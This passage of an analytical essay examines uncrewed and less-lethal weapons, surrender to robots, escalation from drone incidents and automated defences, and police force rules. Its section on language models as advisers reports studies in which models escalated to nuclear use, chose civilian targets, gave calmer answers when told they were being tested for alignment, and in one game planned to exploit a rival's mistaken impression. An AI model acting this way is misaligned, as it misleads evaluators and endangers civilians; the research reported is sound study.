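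The uncrewed boat creates new misunderstandings, though. A fisherman who would understand sailors waving their arms may not know what a flashing light on an empty boat means. He might come closer to look, or try to tow the boat home. If he rams it or shoots at it out of fear, the ship's crew may conclude that he means to attack the ship. A commander may also send the uncrewed boat to challenge boats that the crew would once have watched and left alone, much as police might send an armed robot into situations where officers would have waited.

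The risk is greater if software runs the steps. A program could call, dazzle and fire warning shots on a timer, then label any boat still coming "hostile" and pass it to an armed drone. In the example, that label would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time. The Baltimore County alert changed in a similar way, from a probability to a report of a person with a weapon. It would be safer for the program to report what the boat did, such as keeping its course after ten seconds of glare, and let an officer who can see how little that proves decide whether the boat is hostile. At a road checkpoint, a robot 300 metres up the road would add about 20 seconds of warning for a car at 50 km/h, but a well-lit sign would add the same time and its purpose would already be familiar to drivers.

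### Helping lethal weapons

The main objection to these tools is that they can make killing easier, which is also part of the official case for them. The Department of Defense's list of benefits includes both "de-escalate situations to preclude lethal force" and making lethal weapons more effective and efficient. *Intermediate Force Capabilities*, a summary of the NATO research, says the tools are expected to "facilitate use of lethal force" when such force is justified. According to *Gaming Intermediate Force Capabilities*, SAS-094 also treated them as a way to isolate and weaken targets that soldiers would then engage. For example, glare can keep a machine-gunner from seeing well enough to shoot back.

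A government that buys heat beams to reduce killing may find that its soldiers use them to drive people out of a building and into a street where riflemen are waiting. This use isn't necessarily wrong, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters. It might even spare civilians if it lets an army attack with fewer bombs.

Tear gas in Vietnam is the clearest case of a less-lethal weapon being used to help kill people. When reporters revealed in March 1965 that American and South Vietnamese forces were using it, officials defended it as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians. Sometimes it was, as in September, when a Marine battalion used it on tunnels that sheltered both and reported that the civilians came out without serious injury. As the war went on, American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS, the most common tear gas, much of it to support ordinary attacks.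 Soldiers blew it into tunnels and aircraft dropped it on bunkers to drive people into the open, where infantry, artillery or bombs could kill them.

Russian forces did something similar in Moscow in October 2002, with a much stronger drug. They pumped an anaesthetic gas into a theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages, then shot the militants while they were unconscious. The gas also killed most of the roughly 130 hostages who died.

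### Why armies may not use tear gas

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". It defines these agents as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. Police may still use them, but soldiers may not use them to drive an enemy out of a trench, even though they may shoot him there.

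Vietnam partly explains this seemingly perverse rule, because soldiers in battle often use tear gas before shooting rather than instead of shooting. Soldiers who are gassed also can't tell at once whether the gas is CS or a nerve agent, and an army that assumes it is a nerve agent may retaliate with something deadlier than CS. A complete ban is easier to enforce than one with exceptions for humane uses, but it deprives soldiers of a tool that could occasionally save civilians, as it apparently did in those tunnels. The United States has kept a narrower reading since 1975, when President Ford ordered that American forces could still use riot-control agents in some defensive situations, such as rescuing people or controlling rioting prisoners. Other countries dispute parts of that reading, and the convention doesn't define "method of warfare".

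Drones make the Vietnam tactic easier to carry out. One small drone can drop an irritant grenade into a trench while another waits above with explosives. A reviewer who looked only at the drone with the irritant would see a less-lethal device, just as someone who looks at one drone in a swarm can miss what the orchestration software has decided. A program that assigns drones to hit as many soldiers as possible might pair the two without being ordered to, unless its designers had ruled that out. The convention would still forbid this use of the gas, whether a person or a program released it.

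The ban covers only chemicals, so an army could put a siren or a dazzling laser on the first drone and drive people into the open without breaking the convention. Prohibiting the tactic itself would require another rule.

Russian forces have reportedly used gas in this way in Ukraine. Ukraine has accused them of thousands of attacks with riot-control agents, many by drones that dropped grenades on trenches. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using such agents as a method of warfare, along with chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, reported in November 2024 and again in 2025 that samples Ukraine had collected at the front contained CS, but it did not say who had used the gas. Russia denies the charge and makes similar accusations against Ukraine. The laboratory results are good evidence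 that CS reached Ukrainian trenches, but the evidence for the number of attacks, and for how often explosives followed the gas, comes mostly from statements by Ukraine and its allies.

### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

Armed robots might also save lives by making people surrender. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its machines. According to the brigade's account, reported in *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones* (Fratsyvir, 2025), flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives destroyed Russian bunkers. As another robot approached a damaged shelter, the soldiers inside surrendered, and drones led them to Ukrainian troops, who took them prisoner. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*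 adds that there were two survivors and that a drone's camera had spotted their message on a piece of cardboard.

Other accounts don't match this one well. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, later told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, that the position had fallen "without a single shot being fired". That can be true only if exploding drones don't count as shots. A Philadelphia Inquirer column, *A drone lab on the front lines* (2025), seems to describe the same operation, but with 17 prisoners, a robot that launched a rocket, and a broadcast message to surrender or die. Kottasová and colleagues call the brigade's claim to a historic first hard to corroborate.

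People made the decisions in all of these versions. A pilot miles away steered the machines, and somebody read the cardboard sign and held back the next robot. Zinkevych doubts that fully autonomous weapons should be used on the battlefield, because they might not tell friend from foe.

In January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid released a video of three Russians who approached its machine-gun robot one at a time, took off their gear and lay down. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, while Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, calls it remotely operated. The descriptions probably differ because the robot has software that detects and tracks targets by itself, as Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* reports, but that doesn't mean the software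 decided whether to shoot the three men.

Members of a Ukrainian reconnaissance battalion have given less tidy accounts, which makes them more believable. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), one of them says that some Russians surrendered after hearing a machine gun, without knowing that a robot was firing it. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. In 24 Kanal's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026), a platoon commander from the same battalion described a winter operation, possibly the same one. The Russians had killed a Ukrainian scout. Bomber drones, attack drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun then fired for five to seven minutes, while scouts stayed close enough to talk to the Russians. Four or five Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. The robot clearly helped, but so did the other weapons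 and the scouts nearby.

The largest claimed capture is the hardest to attribute to robots. In October 2026, Ukraine announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in an offensive called Vivaldi. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports a Ukrainian commander's statement that in one assault his forces had airdropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. But prisoners in the army's video described eating bark and drinking from puddles. NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) also reports that the Russians were encircled and short of food and water, conditions that have led soldiers to surrender to ordinary infantry for centuries.

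Nearly all of this evidence comes from the army that took the prisoners or the company that made the robot. Russia publishes such stories too. RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) describes a Russian drone guiding a Ukrainian soldier into captivity. Prisoners on video can't speak freely, and a unit that kills a surrendering soldier is unlikely to publish the footage. Politicians' claims can also be hard to match to an event. When President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that machines alone had taken a position and its defenders had surrendered, 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* could not establish which operation he meant. One operation that seemed to fit had ended with Russian soldiers dead and no reported prisoners. There are no public figures for how often soldiers refused a robot's offer to let them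 surrender, or died trying to accept it.

In most of these cases, the robots or the drones beside them had been attacking minutes earlier, so "coercion without killing" is also too generous a description. The machines may still have saved the last men in the shelter and the infantry who would otherwise have stormed it. For that to work, the soldiers inside must believe that the machine will kill them if they stay and won't if they come out. An exploding robot makes the threat convincing but gives them no reason to believe they will be spared if they surrender.

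### What the law requires

Ukraine has tried to offer that promise through a programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and raises both hands when a small drone appears. The pilot moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the signal, then leads the soldier to Ukrainian troops. A drone with a loudspeaker can do some of this without prior arrangement. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reports that three Russians followed a loudspeaker drone to Ukrainian positions at the end of a two-day operation.

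Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* also cites the Protocol's ban on ordering that there be no survivors. Using a robot to broadcast "surrender or die" probably doesn't breach that ban, because it offers people a way to live. A pilot who then killed someone too badly wounded to defend himself would breach a separate article, which forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) lists attacks on surrendering people among the typical violations committed with uncrewed systems.

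Lawyers disagree about whether someone on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, because a crew in the air can't take prisoners. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes how American helicopter pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to give up, after a lawyer advised that they could not surrender to aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, the military law teachers who wrote the article, think the answer depends on the circumstances. They compare the pilot of a drone used to accept surrenders to a lone infantryman sent by his unit to fetch a group of prisoners. The group would clearly have surrendered once it followed him, even if he were unarmed.

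If they are right, the soldier becomes a prisoner of war when he starts to follow the drone, perhaps kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian. His captors then owe him protection, food and medical care. They would have to tell every other drone unit along the route not to attack him, and a shared map like Delta's would be a good way to do that. If he is hurt and can't walk, they may have to send help. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte also point to an American rule that an army may not refuse a surrender just because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

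All of this assumes that a person is watching. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that surrender is harder to recognise than a tank or a rifle for weapons that choose their own targets. The weapon would have to detect that a man has dropped his gun, left cover and raised his hands, and infer what he means by it. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, and software can label raised arms, while large AI models can read a handwritten sign in a photograph. But the two men near Kharkiv used cardboard to signal their surrender, and a cheap attack drone trained to find soldiers and vehicles might have identified them only as soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) presents autonomous weapons in general more hopefully, as a step towards less brutal war.

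Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon operates by itself. An artillery shell can't accept a surrender either, but it lands within seconds or minutes of somebody's decision to fire. A drone that loses its link just before hitting a target chosen by a pilot is not very different. But if a drone searches for an hour with no link, as Russia's V2U may do, a soldier has plenty of time to surrender and the drone could still kill him. Sparrow considers using a beacon to mark people who have surrendered, though he doubts it would fully solve the problem. Armies would also have to issue these beacons to their own soldiers, which few commanders would want to do.

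## Whether uncrewed and automated systems calm or worsen crises between states

A navy that loses an uncrewed boat to a bomber loses no sailors. Some researchers think this can keep a crisis between governments from growing, because leaders with nobody to mourn or rescue can respond with only a protest about the lost equipment. Others expect the opposite, because governments send drones on missions they would think too risky for a crew, and rivals shoot at drones more readily, so there are more incidents that could escalate. If software also decides when to fire back, two countries' weapons might react to each other before anyone understands what has started.

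Drones could make each incident milder and still make fighting more common. Suppose a country flies ten crewed patrols a year along a rival's coast, the rival shoots down one in 20, and 30 per cent of those losses lead to airstrikes. On average, that leads to airstrikes once every six or seven years. The country then switches to 100 drone flights a year. The rival shoots down one in ten, and only 3 per cent of the losses lead to airstrikes. Each loss is now a tenth as likely to lead to airstrikes, but there are 20 times as many losses, so airstrikes happen twice as often. Drones make airstrikes rarer only if the risk from each loss falls by a larger factor than the number of losses rises.

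### What governments do after losing a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses these incidents to introduce "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that officials who lose a crew are angrier and more willing to take risks than officials who lose only a machine, and have a stronger reason to destroy the weapon responsible.

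He tested this on 28 people with military experience, in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise an American commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

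None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams in the crewed group did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Seven teams is a tiny sample, but if three of them were going to choose strikes whatever they read, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group by luck is one in 35.

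Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to an attack on a drone than to an attack on a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. Officers apparently treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as an attack on people, whether or not anyone dies.

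These results cover only how American military advisers responded to the first loss of an unarmed drone, and a president would also have to consider voters. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could erode restraint. One of his drone teams threatened to use force after the next shootdown, which would make the second loss more dangerous than the first. He also reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. His research therefore supports part of the case that drones worsen crises, as well as the case that they calm them.

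The best-known real test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. By his own account, President Trump was ready to hit three Iranian sites that night but called off the attack ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people might die. He called that many deaths disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a wider war.

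The drone's lack of a crew probably did restrain Trump after Iran shot it down. Even so, the US government planned airstrikes and came within minutes of carrying them out, whereas no drone team in the wargames wanted airstrikes. An Iranian commander also said that Iran had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If so, the lack of a crew also made the shootdown more likely, because it made the drone seem safe enough to hit.

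### Drone incidents in 2025 and 2026

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. NATO jets shot down several of them. Nobody died, and the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, apparently came from a missile that a Polish jet fired at a drone. Poland requested formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank. Days later, Romanian pilots followed another drone for about 50 minutes but held fire because of the danger to people below.

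On 19 September, three crewed Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them and let them leave. Within the same two weeks, NATO had fired at drones but not at crewed jets, and Russia did not retaliate for the drones. This fits both parts of Lin-Greenberg's findings, but the comparison is loose because the drones were flying inland towards towns and the jets were not.

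Similarly, in February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea, and the two governments still held talks in Oman later that week. The war that began at the end of the month had other causes.

After Indian airstrikes on 7 May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, sent large numbers of drones at each other. By India's count, Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in a single night. Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book, quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning steps between doing nothing and sending people. Both countries used that step, but by 10 May they were firing missiles at each other's air bases. A ceasefire came the same day. One case is not enough to tell whether the drones delayed the missile strikes or kept the crisis going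 until they happened.

The restraint in all of these incidents followed the loss of a drone, and it does not extend to attacks in which a drone kills people. After a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### How two automated defences could start a battle

The fear about speed is about weapons that respond to each other. Suppose a warship is 30 kilometres from a rival country's coastal missile battery. Both commanders have set their systems to fire without human approval, and the ship has a patrol drone in the air.

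| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Jamming cuts the drone's satellite signal, and it drifts across the line the battery defends. |
| 4 | The battery's software classifies it as an attack drone and fires an interceptor. |
| 6 | The ship's software detects a missile launch and classifies it as an attack on the ship. |
| 9 | Following a standing rule, the ship fires at the battery's radar. |
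| 12 | The battery's software detects the ship's missiles. |
| 14 | The interceptor destroys the drone. |
| 15 | Following its own rule, the battery fires its anti-ship missiles before it can lose them. |
| 52 | The ship's missiles hit the radar and kill its crew. |
| 115 | The anti-ship missiles reach the ship. |

An officer on the ship who needs 20 seconds to understand the alarm does so at second 26, after both sides have fired at each other's people. Both programs followed their rules, and no one in either country decided to start a battle. If orchestration software connected the ship to a fleet of armed drones, the same rule could launch many of them at once.

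A ten-second delay on the ship would stop the chain of events. By second 16 the interceptor would have hit the drone, and the software could detect that no missile was coming towards the ship. At this range, an interceptor flying at the ship at 900 metres a second would take about 33 seconds to arrive, so the crew would still have 23 seconds to shoot it down after the delay. At ten kilometres the flight would take only 11 seconds, and the same delay could get the crew killed.

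Requiring a human decision at the right point would also work at shorter ranges. The ship's software could shoot down incoming missiles automatically but need an officer's approval to fire at the launcher. The ship would then not fire back at second 9, and the battery would have nothing to respond to. In a real attack, this rule would put the crew at greater risk, since the battery could fire again while the officer was deciding. Still, the rule would work even if only one country adopted it, because the exchange continues only if both programs keep responding.

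Some machines already act at this speed. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, lists programs that counter cyberattacks, systems that protect tanks from rockets, and missile defences. It describes those that only stop incoming weapons as less of a concern, although they could mistake an airliner for a threat.

Writers call the feared result a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the idea of a flash war. Automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes that afternoon, and they began to recover after a Chicago exchange's systems paused trading in one key contract for five seconds. The pause is encouraging, but the exchange could impose it on every trader, and no one has the power to impose one on two hostile armies. The authorities also cancelled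 thousands of trades later, which is impossible with a missile strike.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes how competition could remove the pauses. If fighting becomes too fast for people, each side may feel it has to hand control to machines, even though both would be safer if neither did. People might then lose control over how a war escalates and ends. The reasoning is plausible because a commander who expects to lose the launchers within a minute, as in the battery example, has little reason to wait. But there is no public record of two states' automated weapons fighting such an exchange. The nearest evidence is from 2003, when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that did not return fire.

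### A wargame with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation, tried out some of these ideas in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asia where all of them had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa article describes the players' moves.

In one wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous to show determination. China's players only watched. China then used one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the advice of its AI system, and the American players could not work out why. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarines and drones to stop Japanese shipping, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United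 States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, the first move that killed anyone. China then fired missiles at their fleets and caused casualties. The game ended there, but the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

The uncrewed ship and aircraft made restraint easier for a while, as Lin-Greenberg would expect. But they also seem to have made attacks look low-risk to China's players, and the losses built up until the other side killed a submarine crew in response.

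RAND concluded that escalation is least likely where people make the decisions and most of what the enemy can hit is machines, and most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement and the Chinese forces to the more dangerous one. However, the safer arrangement left China to choose when to escalate.

One game can't separate the effects of these features from those of the particular players on each team. RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the published sequence of moves more clearly shows two causes that slower machines would not have fixed: a baffling move suggested by software and a belief that sinking empty ships was safe.

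### Language models as advisers

The Chinese side's AI adviser was fictional, but armies now test chatbots for planning, as Ukraine is doing with SPECTR. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. He worries that such models already advise people and shape their discussions.

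Early experiments were alarming. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, now long out of date, run simulated countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones.

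In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. A losing model sometimes reduced its violence, but none ever made even a minimal concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

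GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit, winning six of eight. It lost all four of its open-ended games, mostly by holding back. A staff officer who adds "we must decide by midnight" to a question might therefore get more aggressive advice about the same facts. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios could explain part of the difference.

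Nuclear use looks much rarer when a model answers one question at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and none chose actual use in more than 1.9 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the different models and scenarios, and from playing against a rival that retaliates.

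Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who consults such a model once may mistake its answer for a considered judgement, when asking again might have given a different one.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets language models select in simulated wars. Three models each ran 30 simulated air conflicts between six countries. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target in 16.7 per cent of the simulations run by Gemini-2.5, in about a third of those run by GPT-4o and in 66.7 per cent of those run by LLaMA-3.1. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian targets, or on dual-use ones such as railways and power stations, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

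Each simulation allowed about 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was only about 1.4 per cent of the total. These strikes are still a serious failing, because the menu of actions labelled targets such as a refugee camp and a hospital, so the models did not mistake them for military sites. An army that used such a model to draft target lists would need a separate check that removed these entries every time. The test doesn't measure how often a model would propose a hospital if the menu didn't include one.

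Simple changes to a language model's settings or prompt can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Separately, telling the model to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and ended nuclear attacks. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

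They conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their results show that the early findings depended on careless settings. But they tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered immediately would have scored very well. A low temperature also makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is peaceful.

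A newer experiment makes the improvement from prompts harder to trust. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models with it. A buyer who runs an obvious safety test may therefore see calmer advice than a headquarters will get later.

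Experiments like these are good for finding what changes a model's advice, such as a deadline, a setting or a sentence. An army can run the same comparisons on its own software before using it. The experiments are poor at predicting how often a real crisis would turn violent, because the simulated leaders had no citizens to lose and no human staff stood between the model's answer and the action. It is also uncertain whether human staff would help, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants often gave way to random advice from a robot.

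### Telling a machine's error from an order

After the drones entered Poland, governments argued about whether Russia had sent them on purpose. Russia said it had no plans to hit targets there. Belarus, Russia's ally, blamed jamming. Trump said it could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it wasn't.

The number of drones that entered Poland was the main public evidence of intent. Russia launched about 400 drones that night, and 19 crossed the border. If each had a one in 100 chance of straying into Poland, independently of the others, about four would have done so, and the odds of 19 or more would be far below one in a million. But drones can go wrong together. Jamming can push a whole group off course, and a fault in shared software can affect every drone that runs it. Drones running the same program might all make the same mistake and keep going,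 but 19 pilots would not, so 19 crewed aircraft that crossed a border together would almost certainly be following orders.

In Payne's simulation, a random accident sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew. The rival saw the action and had to guess the reason. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases the model had chosen a lower step that an accident raised to all-out war.

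People misread each other even when no machines are involved. In an amphibious-warfare simulation described in a U.S. Department of Defense record (file dated July 2014), China's side moved long-range nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. The American side took this as a signal of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. China's side then deployed its own submarines as a signal, but the intelligence about this never reached the American side.

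Neither side can see how autonomous the other's systems are. The players in RAND's game switched their systems to more autonomous modes to show commitment, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. From outside, a ship with fully autonomous defences looks just like one whose crew must approve each shot. A government can announce which mode it is using, but it could be bluffing. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. In the exchange between the ship and the battery, for example, the captain might turn away to show that they don't want a fight, and the battery's software might have no rule that accounts for the turn.

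Doubt about intent can also calm a crisis. A government that doesn't want to retaliate can accept an explanation it only half believes, such as a software failure, which lets both sides back down. But the excuse becomes less believable each time a state uses it, and states that send drones deliberately also have a strong incentive to use it, which makes a real error harder to explain.

A warning before a drone arrives is more convincing than an excuse afterwards. Poland's top general said that Belarus had warned his forces about drones heading towards Poland and that the warning had helped. After an error, a state could recall its other drones, which it would be unlikely to do during a planned attack. It could also share flight data that showed the fault, but armies will be reluctant to do this because the data would also show a rival how the drones navigate and how to jam them.

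A government whose faulty drone has frightened a rival may choose not to admit the error, because the rival's fear could be useful. In one of Payne's games, the AI model Gemini wrote after an accident that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure the territory it had gained.

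## How much autonomy policing rules allow

Police answer to courts, legislators and often a city council, any of which could set an autonomy threshold for police robots, but few have done so. No one can impose a common limit on the machines of two rival armies. In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says most American police departments have no policy on acceptable uses of drones and robots. Without a special rule, the same legal tests apply to force used by a robot as to force used by an officer.

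### The legal tests for police force

The best-known international tests are in the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990. Human-rights courts often rely on the Principles, although they are not a treaty.

Under the test of necessity, police must try non-violent means first wherever they can, and must stop using force once the need for it ends. They may fire a gun at someone only to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when "strictly unavoidable" to protect life.

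Even necessary force must be proportionate. Shooting a fleeing shoplifter might be the only way to stop him, but it would still be unlawful because the harm far outweighs the offence. Before using a gun, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond, unless the delay would put someone in serious danger or the warning would be pointless.

The UN's 2020 guidance applies necessity and proportionality to less-lethal weapons too. It advises police to use tools such as handheld pepper spray and rubber bullets only against an imminent threat of injury, so an officer should not spray a man merely because he won't move. These tests require judging each case individually, because whether force is necessary depends on what the person is doing and what else might work.

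Using a robot instead of an officer can change whether force passes the tests. Suppose a man with a knife refuses to leave an empty car park. An officer two metres away may need to spray him. If only a robot is near him, he threatens nobody and the police can wait. Spraying him would then probably fail the necessity test, even if a human operator approved it.

American law makes this harder to apply. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions. A remote operator is not on the scene and, as Governing points out, a robot has no life to fear for. If a court gave remote operators the same leeway, it would be excusing force because of a fear they had no reason to feel.

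### Heyns's case for a human decision

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, he set out why uncrewed weapons suit policing even less than war. His argument has five premises:

1. Police have a duty to protect everyone under the state's authority, including the suspect. Soldiers have no such duty towards enemy fighters.
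2. Police must therefore consider the circumstances of each case before using force, including what the person intends.
3. Machines are poor at understanding intentions and the subtleties of human behaviour, so they may be unable to judge how much force is permissible.
4. Uncrewed systems generally can't capture anyone, so police who rely on them will use force where an officer could have made an arrest.
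5. Force from a machine can be an affront to human dignity even when it is mild. Heyns's example was a drone used on striking mineworkers.

The report called only for "serious consideration" of whether such weapons could ever be lawful in policing. Heyns went further elsewhere, concluding that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. He deliberately included less-lethal weapons because he had come to think that the word "lethal" in his earlier term, "lethal autonomous robots", wrongly left out police uses.

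The first two premises are hard to dispute because they restate the law. They require that someone or something judge each case, but only the third premise rules out a program as the judge. That premise is a claim about what software can do, and software has improved since 2014, though judging intent remains difficult.

The fourth premise counts against remote control as well as autonomy, and Heyns accepted this. In UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he says that remotely controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people who need it. A case from Lubbock, Texas, is a partial exception. According to Governing, police there used a robot in 2024 to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned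 him down. This was a kind of capture, but it was also a use of force.

The dignity premise would still apply if the software were perfect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a thesis at Leiden University, similarly argues that autonomous weapons may be able to follow the rules on fighting in war, but that humans should still decide where values conflict, because anything less violates human dignity. But it is hard to say what a human decision adds for the person who gets hurt. A miner gassed by a drone may feel just as humiliated whether a pilot or a program controls it, and being shot by a panicking officer is not obviously more respectful than being gassed by either.

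### Could a machine pass the tests better?

Suppose officers wrongly use spray in three of every 100 tense encounters, and a well-tested program would do so in one. Requiring officers to make the decision would then mean spraying two more harmless people per 100 encounters. A program doesn't get frightened or angry, and it can record exactly what it detected.

A defender of Heyns could reply that the law examines each use of force rather than an average. Someone whom an officer sprays by mistake can ask in court what the officer believed and why, whereas the only explanation for a program's decision may be that a score passed a threshold. But a score and a video may be better evidence than an officer's memory, which weakens this reply.

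Repeated errors are a bigger problem, because every robot running the same program can mistake a folded white cane for a baton, while other officers don't usually repeat one officer's mistake. But a single update could correct every robot without the years it takes to retrain thousands of officers.

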